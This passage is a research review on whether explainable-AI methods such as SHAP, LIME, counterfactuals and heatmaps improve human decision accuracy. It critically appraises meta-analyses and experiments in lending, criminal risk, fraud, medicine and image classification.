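People given AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Most of this gain seems to come from the advice, since adding an explanation to the advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. For the comparison with no support, the figure is about 64%.

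The gain in correct decisions depends on how much people's scores vary. In experiments of this kind, the standard deviation is mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. If it is 10 points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations raises accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 more correct decisions a day for a bank that handles 10,000 cases daily. If officers spend 30 seconds reading each explanation, each additional correct decision takes nearly an hour of staff time. That may be worthwhile for large loans, where one mistake is expensive, but probably not for small ones.

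An average this small could result from large benefits in some experiments and harm in others. Haag estimates that about half of the variation between results is not due to chance. But dropping the five most unusual of the 68 comparisons reduced that share to 15% and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, though five is not many more than the three or so expected by chance. These figures suggest that the effect of explanations was small in most of the settings researchers have tried, whereas Haag concludes that it depends heavily on the setting.

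### Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals

Haag also split the comparisons with AI-only support by type of explanation. Example-based explanations, which show similar cases, are a useful reference point, though they are not among the five methods compared here. The article counts come from Haag's list of included work, and some articles tested several types.

| Type of explanation | Articles | Gain over AI-only support | 95% interval |
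|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 19 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 7 | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the result for feature attributions is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the other two types are ineffective, because significance depends on precision as well as the size of an effect. The estimate for examples is nearly as large as the one for feature attributions, but its interval is more than twice as wide because fewer researchers have tested examples. With an interval that wide, even an effect of 0.11 would not have been significant.

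Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation (p = 0.49), so this result doesn't support ranking them. The estimated effect is 0.13 standard deviations larger for feature attributions than for counterfactuals. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for that gap is roughly −0.12 to 0.38. Counterfactuals could therefore be slightly better than feature attributions, or worse by more than a third of a standard deviation.

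The same interval is far too wide to show that the types are equally good. Haag concludes that the type of explanation "does not systematically affect human task performance", which is a stronger claim than the data support. To show that two types are practically equal, a researcher would first have to choose a difference too small to matter, say 0.05, and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit.

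Researchers also tested the explanation types on different tasks. If counterfactuals were tested on harder tasks, they would look worse for that reason alone. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different explanations of the same cases avoids this problem.

### What each category contains

The categories are too broad to help with choosing between SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. "Feature attribution" includes scores from SHAP and LIME, heatmaps over images and highlighted words in text, some of which came from a model's attention. The average could be 0.11 even if SHAP helped and heatmaps did harm. Haag didn't compare individual methods because too few studies reported the necessary details.

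The counterfactual category is also mixed, because Haag included anchors in it. An anchor is a rule made up of features that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the others. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, "high debt and missed payments" is an anchor, since the model refuses anyone with both problems. A counterfactual would describe what has to change for approval. Haag calls anchors the logical opposite of counterfactuals but groups them together because people interpret them for similar purposes. Two of the six articles in the counterfactual row used anchors or similar rules, so the estimate of −0.02 is weak evidence about the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

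Some AI-only groups saw only a prediction, while others also saw how confident the model was. If confidence scores help people spot doubtful advice, an explanation has less to add in the experiments that included those scores.

### Matching the explanation to the task

Haag uses cognitive fit theory to interpret the finding that no type of explanation was clearly best. Iris Vessey developed the theory to explain why people sometimes do better with graphs and sometimes with tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information in front of them. When the information is in a form that suits the task, they can use it directly. Otherwise they have to convert it first, which takes effort and leads to mistakes.

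A loan officer deciding quickly whether an application is sound might find a short list of reasons easy to use, whereas a counterfactual requires imagining a different applicant. If the officer is instead advising the applicant on how to get approved, the counterfactual already shows what would need to change, while a list of scores would have to be converted into advice. On this view, the best type of explanation depends on the task.

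This theory is plausible, and some of the experiments that Haag cites are consistent with it. However, Haag didn't rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test the theory. A proper test would require researchers to predict which explanation suits which task before seeing the results, because almost any results could fit the theory if they decided afterwards.

### Weaker studies reported larger gains

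Haag assessed each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The checklist covers, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards, and whether they might have reported only their more favourable results. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

The gain from explanations over AI-only support was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns (−0.04 to 0.25) and 0.28 in those with a high risk (0.11 to 0.45). The differences between these groups were significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. Haag reports the 0.11 gain as significant, but its interval includes zero, so either the interval or the claim of significance appears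 to be wrong.

The true average is therefore probably below 0.09. It may be even lower than the estimate from the low-risk studies, because Haag rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan. Without such a plan, researchers can more easily choose a flattering analysis. But only four studies had a high risk of bias, and something else about them, such as their tasks, may explain their large gains. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies reported the larger gain, 0.62 compared with 0.37.

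Haag found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the meta-analysis covers only classification tasks, so it can't show whether explanations help people estimate a quantity such as a house price. It measures accuracy but not decision time or overreliance. Haag excluded within-subject experiments, which discarded many results. Haag also excluded experiments that showed explanations only after each decision, though those explanations might have taught people something useful for the next decision.

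### Earlier meta-analyses

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar average from only nine articles. Explanations produced a gain of 0.07 over AI-only support (−0.15 to 0.30; 999 participants), and explanations with advice produced a gain of 0.59 over no support (0.39 to 0.79). Eight of the nine articles are also in Haag's collection, so the two meta-analyses agree partly because they share data. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, while Haag allowed them in the AI-only groups.

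Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall. For explanations compared with AI-only support, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. On that evidence, a bank testing its own explanations could find substantial harm or substantial benefit. Haag's larger collection gives a more precise average but no prediction interval.

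Their most striking result was that, compared with no support, people gained 0.72 from advice with explanations on text but only 0.01 on tables. The advice itself may have caused this difference, so the result doesn't show that explanations work better on text. The results for tables also came from just two articles, in which people mostly predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release.

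Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone.

Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should therefore pay less attention to explanations. But they compared conditions with and without explanations across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. With that much variation, they could easily have missed an effect of 0.09. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, which is a much better way to isolate what explanations add.

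The relative skill of people and AI mattered far more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its verdicts. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

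It may also be better not to show people the AI's advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions with explanations, involving 1,423 people. Collecting judgements from people and the AI independently and then combining them was more accurate than giving people advice with explanations in 11 of the 16. It was less accurate on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

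### Explanations with feedback

The newest synthesis suggests that explanations may help more when people find out whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 articles that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback about the correct answers. Only 10 of the articles included conditions with such feedback.

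When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think that people need feedback to learn when the AI is reliable, and that explanations give them something to associate with its successes and failures. For example, an officer might notice that the model is often wrong when it puts most of the weight on job tenure.

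None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the experiments could explain why those with feedback had better results. The estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 comparisons. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Two trials from 2026 tested explanations written in ordinary language. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which was barely statistically significant. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people relied more on the AI when a language model explained its predictions, but on average they were no more accurate than with the predictions alone.

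Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A bank could instead train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the explanation with each case and the outcome right after they decide.

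## Experiments on decisions made from tables and text

A bank can't use pooled averages to choose between SHAP and counterfactuals, but some experiments compare different explanations on the same cases. Most of them involve laypeople and tables of personal data, and a few involve professionals.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation with the model's prediction alone. Feature importance shows how much each feature counts, and feature contribution also shows which way it pushed the prediction, as SHAP and LIME do. The other two kinds were similar cases and counterfactuals. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Everyone judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after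 seeing the model's prediction.

Wang and Yin chose one task about reoffending and one about forests because people know different amounts about the two subjects. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model better, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

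Prior knowledge made a large difference. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), an extended version with three experiments, reports that many explanations met none of the three criteria when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, feature contribution met more of the criteria than the other kinds of explanation, even for a complex model. This makes sense, because most people have some idea whether five earlier convictions should raise a defendant's risk, but few could say whether a particular soil type makes spruce more likely.

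However, the two tasks differ in more than familiarity, and researchers can't randomly assign people to know about a subject. Feeling knowledgeable is also different from being good at the task. In a later experiment, laypeople without AI support predicted reoffending correctly 63.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People can also understand a model better without making better decisions, so a bank still needs to know how explanations affect accuracy.

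### SHAP and counterfactuals for the same defendants

Many US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) trained a model on public records of defendants and tested whether explaining its scores helped people judge the risk that a defendant would commit another crime. They recruited 559 people online, and each rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10.

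One group saw only the defendants' profiles, and another also saw the model's scores. The other four groups saw the scores with an explanation. Two of these groups had SHAP lists of the features that raised or lowered the predicted risk. One saw the full list, and the other saw only the strongest feature in each direction. The last two groups saw three DiCE counterfactuals per defendant. For one group, the counterfactuals could change any feature, and for the other they could change only age, past convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

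Ibrahim and colleagues scored each rating by converting it to a probability and subtracting its squared error from 1. A rating of 8 out of 10 therefore scores 0.96 if the defendant reoffended and 0.36 if not. The model's average score was 0.80. In the table, the gain is how far each group's average score moved from that of people without the model towards the model's average.

| What people saw besides the profile | Average score | Gain |
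|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and complete SHAP lists | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and strongest SHAP features | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals changing any feature | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals changing three features | 0.74 | 38% |

None of the four explanations significantly improved on the model's score alone, and the average for each was the same or slightly lower. All four explanation groups did better than people without the model. If Ibrahim and colleagues had left out the score-only group, they could easily have credited the explanations with a gain that came from the score.

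The results are also modest in absolute terms. Someone who answered 5 for every defendant would have scored 0.75, about as much as most of the groups with AI support and more than people without the model, who scored about 0.71, judging by the gains in the table.

One result from Ibrahim and colleagues favours counterfactuals. When the model's score was misleading, people who saw counterfactuals that could change any feature did significantly better than people who saw only the score. But their overall average was no higher, so they probably did slightly worse when the model was right. People would show the same pattern if they simply followed the model less often, even if they couldn't spot its mistakes. The researchers also tested four explanations on many outcomes, so one or two results with p-values just below 0.05 could be due to chance.

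The participants' comments suggest why counterfactuals didn't help more. Some people found them irrelevant because they showed what could have changed the model's decision but not why the model made it. Others ignored them because the changes were too extreme, such as very many convictions or big differences in age. Better counterfactuals might have helped more, so the result applies to DiCE as Ibrahim and colleagues set it up. People found most of the explanations moderately useful, but those who rated them more useful didn't make better predictions.

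Explanations also did not correct a misunderstanding about race. The profiles included race, which the model didn't use, but one participant thought the model had given different scores to defendants who differed only in race. On average, people lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points when they saw only the score and 0.59 with counterfactuals that could change any feature. Some participants said they expected algorithms to be racist, so they may have been correcting for a bias they assumed.

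### SHAP and counterfactuals for loan requests

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, used a task much closer to the loan officer's. They asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to accept or reject eight loan requests. Participants first practised on eight other requests and learned the right answer after each one.

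The study had six groups of about 48 participants each. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, three DiCE counterfactuals, three similar cases, or an anchor, which is a rule that is enough to determine the prediction.

No two groups differed significantly in accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP to do best. Using regression, they estimated that SHAP raised the odds of a correct decision by about 40% (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals by about 48% (p = 0.015). Neither estimate met the threshold of p < 0.01 that they had set beforehand because they were testing several hypotheses.

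They nonetheless write in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy and that SHAP did not. The estimates of 40% and 48% are too close, given their uncertainty, to support this contrast. With 48 people per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.57 standard deviations or more. It is therefore weak evidence that either method is better than AI-only support, and practically no evidence that one method is better than the other.

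In further analyses, Cau and Spano found that people shown counterfactuals followed the AI more when it was right and found those decisions easier. Ibrahim and colleagues instead found the benefit when the model was wrong. Counterfactuals might work differently for decisions about loans than for decisions about defendants, but it seems at least as likely that one or both patterns arose by chance.

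The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds of following a recommendation were about 3.4 times as high when the AI reported high confidence. But only two of the four high-confidence recommendations were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones, so people were more likely to follow the less accurate advice. Cau and Spano had deliberately included extra errors, so the AI was right on only five of the eight requests, although participants read that its accuracy was 83%. Confidence might match accuracy better on a bank's own cases, but the bank should check this before displaying the confidence figure.

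Cau and Spano also asked participants who saw explanations what had mattered most to their decisions. The participants ranked the loan details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Yet the AI's confidence had strongly affected their decisions. People may not notice what influences them, which is a good reason not to choose an explanation method by asking users which part of the screen helped.

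### Counterfactuals and overreliance

Reading a counterfactual takes some thought because people have to compare the real case with an imaginary one, and that effort might make them examine the AI's advice more critically. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) describes a test of this idea with seven therapists and ten laypeople, who judged how well stroke survivors moved. They had advice from an AI that used measurements such as joint angles. All of them worked with both feature importance and counterfactuals, which showed how an abnormal movement would have to change for the AI to classify it as normal.

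Counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature importance. With either explanation, people did better than they had alone when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice hurt the therapists' performance less than the laypeople's. But both groups trusted feature importance more than counterfactuals, and found it more useful and less frustrating.

With only 17 participants, the 21% is a very rough estimate. It is also a comparison between two types of explanation, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals improve on the AI's advice alone. If feature importance had increased overreliance and counterfactuals had left it unchanged, the result could have been the same.

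### Predicting the system's answers

People don't always prefer importance scores. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested explanations of an app that used five facts, such as a person's weight and number of drinks, to estimate whether they had drunk too much to drive. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4, while a causal explanation would be that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit.

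The 127 participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people, with feedback and an explanation after each one. They then predicted 40 more answers without either. Across both rounds, they were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Counterfactuals did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than causal explanations.

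The advantage over the control group was about two more correct predictions in every 40. It was similar in the second round, when nobody could see an explanation, so people had apparently learned something about the app. They also did better on questions about a feature with two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, than on questions about a number, such as weight. A bank might therefore make a counterfactual easier to understand by writing "if the payment record had been good instead of poor" rather than giving two credit scores.

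Warren and colleagues also measured satisfaction and trust. Satisfaction averaged 27.8 with counterfactuals, 25.9 in the control group and 22.8 with causal explanations, and trust followed the same order. Only the differences between counterfactual and causal explanations were significant. People may have disliked the causal sentences because they repeated a fact already on the screen.

This experiment measured simulatability, which is how well participants could predict the app's answers. Those answers counted as correct by definition, so participants never had to notice a mistake or reject the app's advice. The results support using counterfactuals to teach people how a system behaves, but they don't show whether counterfactuals help people decide when to follow its advice.

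### Rules compared with the AI's advice alone

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared AI advice with and without an explanation. They asked 300 people to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. Each person made 50 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was correct about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income.

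The explanations were anchors, a method Alufaisan and colleagues call "anchor LIME". Despite the name, the experiment did not test LIME, because participants saw only rules, without LIME's weights for individual features.

On the income task, people did better with the AI than without it, but adding the rules made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the AI nor the rules clearly helped. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice, especially on income, but the rules did not significantly improve their ability to do this. The rules also did not significantly slow people down, which may mean that many participants barely read them.

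Only 14 of the 200 people with AI support were more accurate than the AI itself. Ten of them had seen no explanation and four had seen one. Alufaisan and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the numbers are too small to suggest that the explanatory rules did harm. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help when people get feedback, but everyone in this experiment got immediate feedback on every decision, and the rules still produced no clear gain.

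With 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.56 standard deviations. The standard deviation of accuracy between people was roughly 10 percentage points, so this is a gain of five or six points. Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result. That is fair for a medium-sized effect, but the experiment could easily have missed an average gain of one point.

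### Highlighted words

Alufaisan and colleagues noticed that, in the experiments they knew of, explanations had helped with hotel reviews and photographs of food but not with tables about loans, defendants, house prices or incomes. They suggested that explanations might help only when people grasp the subject intuitively.

Experiments on other texts give this idea little support. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked people to judge whether others would consider a social media post toxic. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with an unreliable model, even though most people can recognise an insult and so should be able to tell whether a highlighted word matters. The explanations did make the task less tiring, which could help moderators who read hundreds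 of posts a day. Explanations also made almost no difference to accuracy in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on book and beer reviews.

The gain on hotel reviews probably came from people more often following a model much more accurate than they were, not from their familiarity with the subject. Readers already judge toxic posts fairly well, so following the model more often would help them much less.

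### SHAP against a placebo

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, compared SHAP with a placebo. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and asked which model would be more accurate. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

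One group saw SHAP scores, and another saw random numbers in an identical bar chart. Two other groups saw the weights of ridge and lasso regressions, simple linear models that many researchers consider easy to interpret without a separate explanation method. Half of each group saw models with 19 numerical features, and the other half saw models with eight additional features, most of them categorical. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

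| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

With the larger set of features, participants who saw random numbers as a placebo explanation picked the better model 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against this. That rule would have been right in six out of ten comparisons. Participants who saw SHAP were right 69.5% of the time, a gain of 9.3 points over the placebo. Comparing SHAP with a coin toss instead would have overstated its benefit as nearly 20 points.

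With 19 features, SHAP did only 3.1 points better than the placebo, which could easily be chance. Ridge weights did better than the placebo with 19 features but 13.5 points worse with 27, so an explanation can evidently lead people to a worse choice than random numbers. The charts showed between one and 19 features, and showing more made no clear difference.

This is the best evidence here that people can learn something from SHAP scores that they can't learn from an equally convincing chart of random numbers. But Dinu and colleagues tested a developer's decision, choosing between two models. They did not test the decisions of someone like a loan officer, who has one model and has to judge each recommendation. The ridge and lasso groups also saw different models from the SHAP group, so their results don't isolate the effect of the explanation.

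### A display of the model's bias

A display can warn people that the model may be unfair instead of explaining a single recommendation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that resembled a SHAP plot but purportedly showed how much each feature contributed to ethnic bias in the AI. They asked each of 48 people to grant or refuse parole under three conditions, in varying order: without AI, with AI advice, and with both the advice and the chart.

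Daish and colleagues asked people to predict who would reoffend, but did not use a real model to advise them. They made the advice right half the time and filled the charts with random numbers, so neither could help. As one would expect, accuracy stayed almost the same.

They measured unfairness as the absolute difference between a person's accuracy for men and for women, or for Black and white candidates. By this measure, people were much fairer with the chart, but they also made more decisions in that condition, which alone would shrink the measured gap. An unbiased person who judges four men and four women can easily get three of one group and two of the other right, a gap of 25 percentage points. A gap that large is much less likely with 16 of each. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected from an unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right on every case.

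| | No AI | AI advice | Advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap between men and women (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap between Black and white candidates (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected without any bias (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The measured gaps are no larger than those an unbiased person would show, and they shrink at about the same rate. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results. The calculation in the table suggests that they did, at least for gaps in accuracy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the chart made people fairer, and none about SHAP or counterfactuals. To test the chart properly, researchers would need to give everyone the same number of decisions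 in each condition.

### Professionals with LIME and SHAP

Fraud analysts often see a model's score when deciding whether to approve suspicious payments. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter with professional analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. TreeInterpreter explains a decision tree's output by following a case from the top of the tree to a leaf and recording how the average output changes at each step.

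The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation added. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster but less accurate, and all three explanation methods recovered part of the lost accuracy. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations hardly varied between transactions.

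These results give companies some reason to add explanations to screens that already show a score, though some of the improvement may have come from practice because the analysts saw the explanations last. Where explanations only partly repair the harm done by a score, companies also have reason to reconsider the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. One important change was to account for the money at stake. If every decision counts equally, an analyst who stops ten frauds of $20 and misses one of $2,000 is right ten times out of eleven, even though the shop saves $200 and loses $2,000. With this design, they found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved the analysts' decisions.

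The follow-up shows that a method can appear to help on one measure of success but not on the one that matters to the business. A bank, for example, would need to count the money lost on defaults and on good customers turned away, instead of the percentage of correct decisions. The follow-up doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, since a small benefit is hard to detect when the amounts in the follow-up vary so much.

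These fraud studies are also among the few in which people used both LIME and SHAP for the same work. The analysts disliked LIME, but the studies give no other good reason to expect better decisions from one method than from the other.

Doctors may need more explanation than a SHAP plot gives. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, asked 63 physicians and surgeons how much blood to order before operations. The doctors gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise it. Some recommendations came without an explanation, some with only a SHAP plot, and some with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical terms.

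The study measured how far doctors moved towards the AI's recommendation. A doctor who planned to order two units, saw a recommendation of four and settled on three scored 0.5 for moving half the distance. The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with the SHAP plot added, and 0.73 with both the plot and a clinical explanation. Doctors also trusted the system most when they had both the plot and the explanation.

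The SHAP plot therefore influenced the doctors, and the clinical explanation added about as much influence again. But the measure counts any movement towards the AI's recommendation as acceptance, whether or not the recommendation was right, so it can't show that patients would have been better off. No doctors saw the clinical explanation without the plot, so a few sentences in familiar language might have had the same effect on their own.

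## Experiments on decisions made from images, especially in medicine

Heatmaps have usually added little to the AI's answer when people classify images, even though these people can check the AI more easily than the doctors who ordered blood could. Those doctors had only their own experience to check the AI's number against, while people judging an image can see the evidence, and a heatmap shows them roughly which part of it the AI used. Heatmaps have been more useful for finding faults in a model.

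### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 laypeople whether a convolutional network had labelled photographs correctly. About half of them judged photographs of many kinds of object, and the rest judged only photographs of dogs, labelled by breed. Everyone saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence.

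One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw heatmaps, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. As a placebo, the last group saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in any picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

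| Added to the photograph, label and confidence | Objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On images of objects, Grad-CAM did no better than the placebo or no explanation, while similar photographs did significantly better than Grad-CAM. On images of dogs, similar photographs and Extremal Perturbation both did significantly worse than no explanation.

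These were unusually hard tests. Only a third of the labels were right, and another third belonged to adversarial images, which had been altered slightly to fool the network. A person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group that judged dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs by leaving out the adversarial images and weighting the others by how often each kind occurs. They compared people's accuracy to that of a simple program that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. On objects, the program was right 80.8% of the time, people with confidence scores 84.8%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. This is complementary performance, and heatmaps seem to have contributed to it. But every heatmap group, including the placebo group, beat the program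 by about 6 to 8 points, which means that much of the extra gain can't have come from learning how the network worked.

The program identified dog breeds correctly 81.1% of the time, compared with about 76.5% for people who had confidence scores or heatmaps. People with confidence scores alone also did worse than the program, so the heatmaps weren't the only cause of the lower accuracy. Most laypeople can recognise a teapot but can't tell similar breeds apart, so they had little basis for overruling the program.

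On ordinary dog pictures, only people who saw similar photographs did better than the program, scoring 82.9%. A Grad-CAM map often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong, but photographs of the supposed breed let people compare them with the dog in the picture. This doesn't work when the network confuses two breeds that look almost identical. On adversarial dog pictures, both the photographs and the heatmaps tended to make people accept wrong labels.

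Similar photographs also did better than Grad-CAM in a follow-up with machine learning researchers. The six researchers shown similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five shown Grad-CAM, but eleven people are too few to establish which helps more.

### Do automatic scores predict human results?

Developers often grade heatmaps without involving users. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Other scores measure how much the highlighted area overlaps the box.

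Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how often people judged the label correctly when they saw the heatmap. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so no score accounted for more than about 5% of the variation. In the other comparisons, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

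Noise probably makes these correlations look weaker than they are. Some combinations of image and explanation had only two viewers, which gives a very rough measure of how well people do with that heatmap. The analysis also compares images explained by the same method, so it doesn't show whether a method with a higher average score helps people more.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that automatic scores typically disagreed with human results, whether they measured faithfulness to the model or similarity to the regions that people consider important. A hospital therefore can't rely on pointing-game results to choose between two heatmap methods.

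### An ideal heatmap

Heatmaps may fail to help because they are inaccurate or because people can't do much with a highlighted region. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to separate these two causes in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. Besides Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, they tested an artificial "oracle" heatmap, drawn by simple rules so that images with the same correct answer mostly had the same highlighting. Real heatmaps are unlikely to indicate the answer so clearly.

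The participants had experience with machine learning and did one of two tasks. In one, they chose which of two networks was more likely to detect a train or bus correctly. One network had learned from wrongly labelled pictures and mostly detected cars. In the other task, participants predicted whether a network would change its answer after someone blurred part of the picture. Both groups studied 32 examples before their test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people who saw no heatmaps and those who saw them during both practice and the test.

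| Heatmap | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Oracle | 75.6 | 68.1 |

No group differed significantly from the one without heatmaps after correction for multiple comparisons. But the oracle group scored 8 points higher on one task and 11 on the other, with margins of error around 10 points. The percentages fit groups of only about six people. For instance, 67.8% is 61 correct answers out of 90, or six people with 15 questions each. So the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit from an ideal heatmap, let alone a modest one from Grad-CAM.

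The participants' own descriptions of the networks are more informative. In the blurring task, the network's answer didn't change if it had found no train or bus in the original picture. Of the people without heatmaps, 83% mentioned this, compared with 33% of those with the oracle and 12.5% of those with real heatmaps. Im and colleagues suggest that people were so busy interpreting each heatmap that they overlooked simple patterns across the pictures. In the other task, the oracle helped more people notice that one network reacted to cars, but their choices didn't improve significantly.

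### Tasks that benefit from heatmaps

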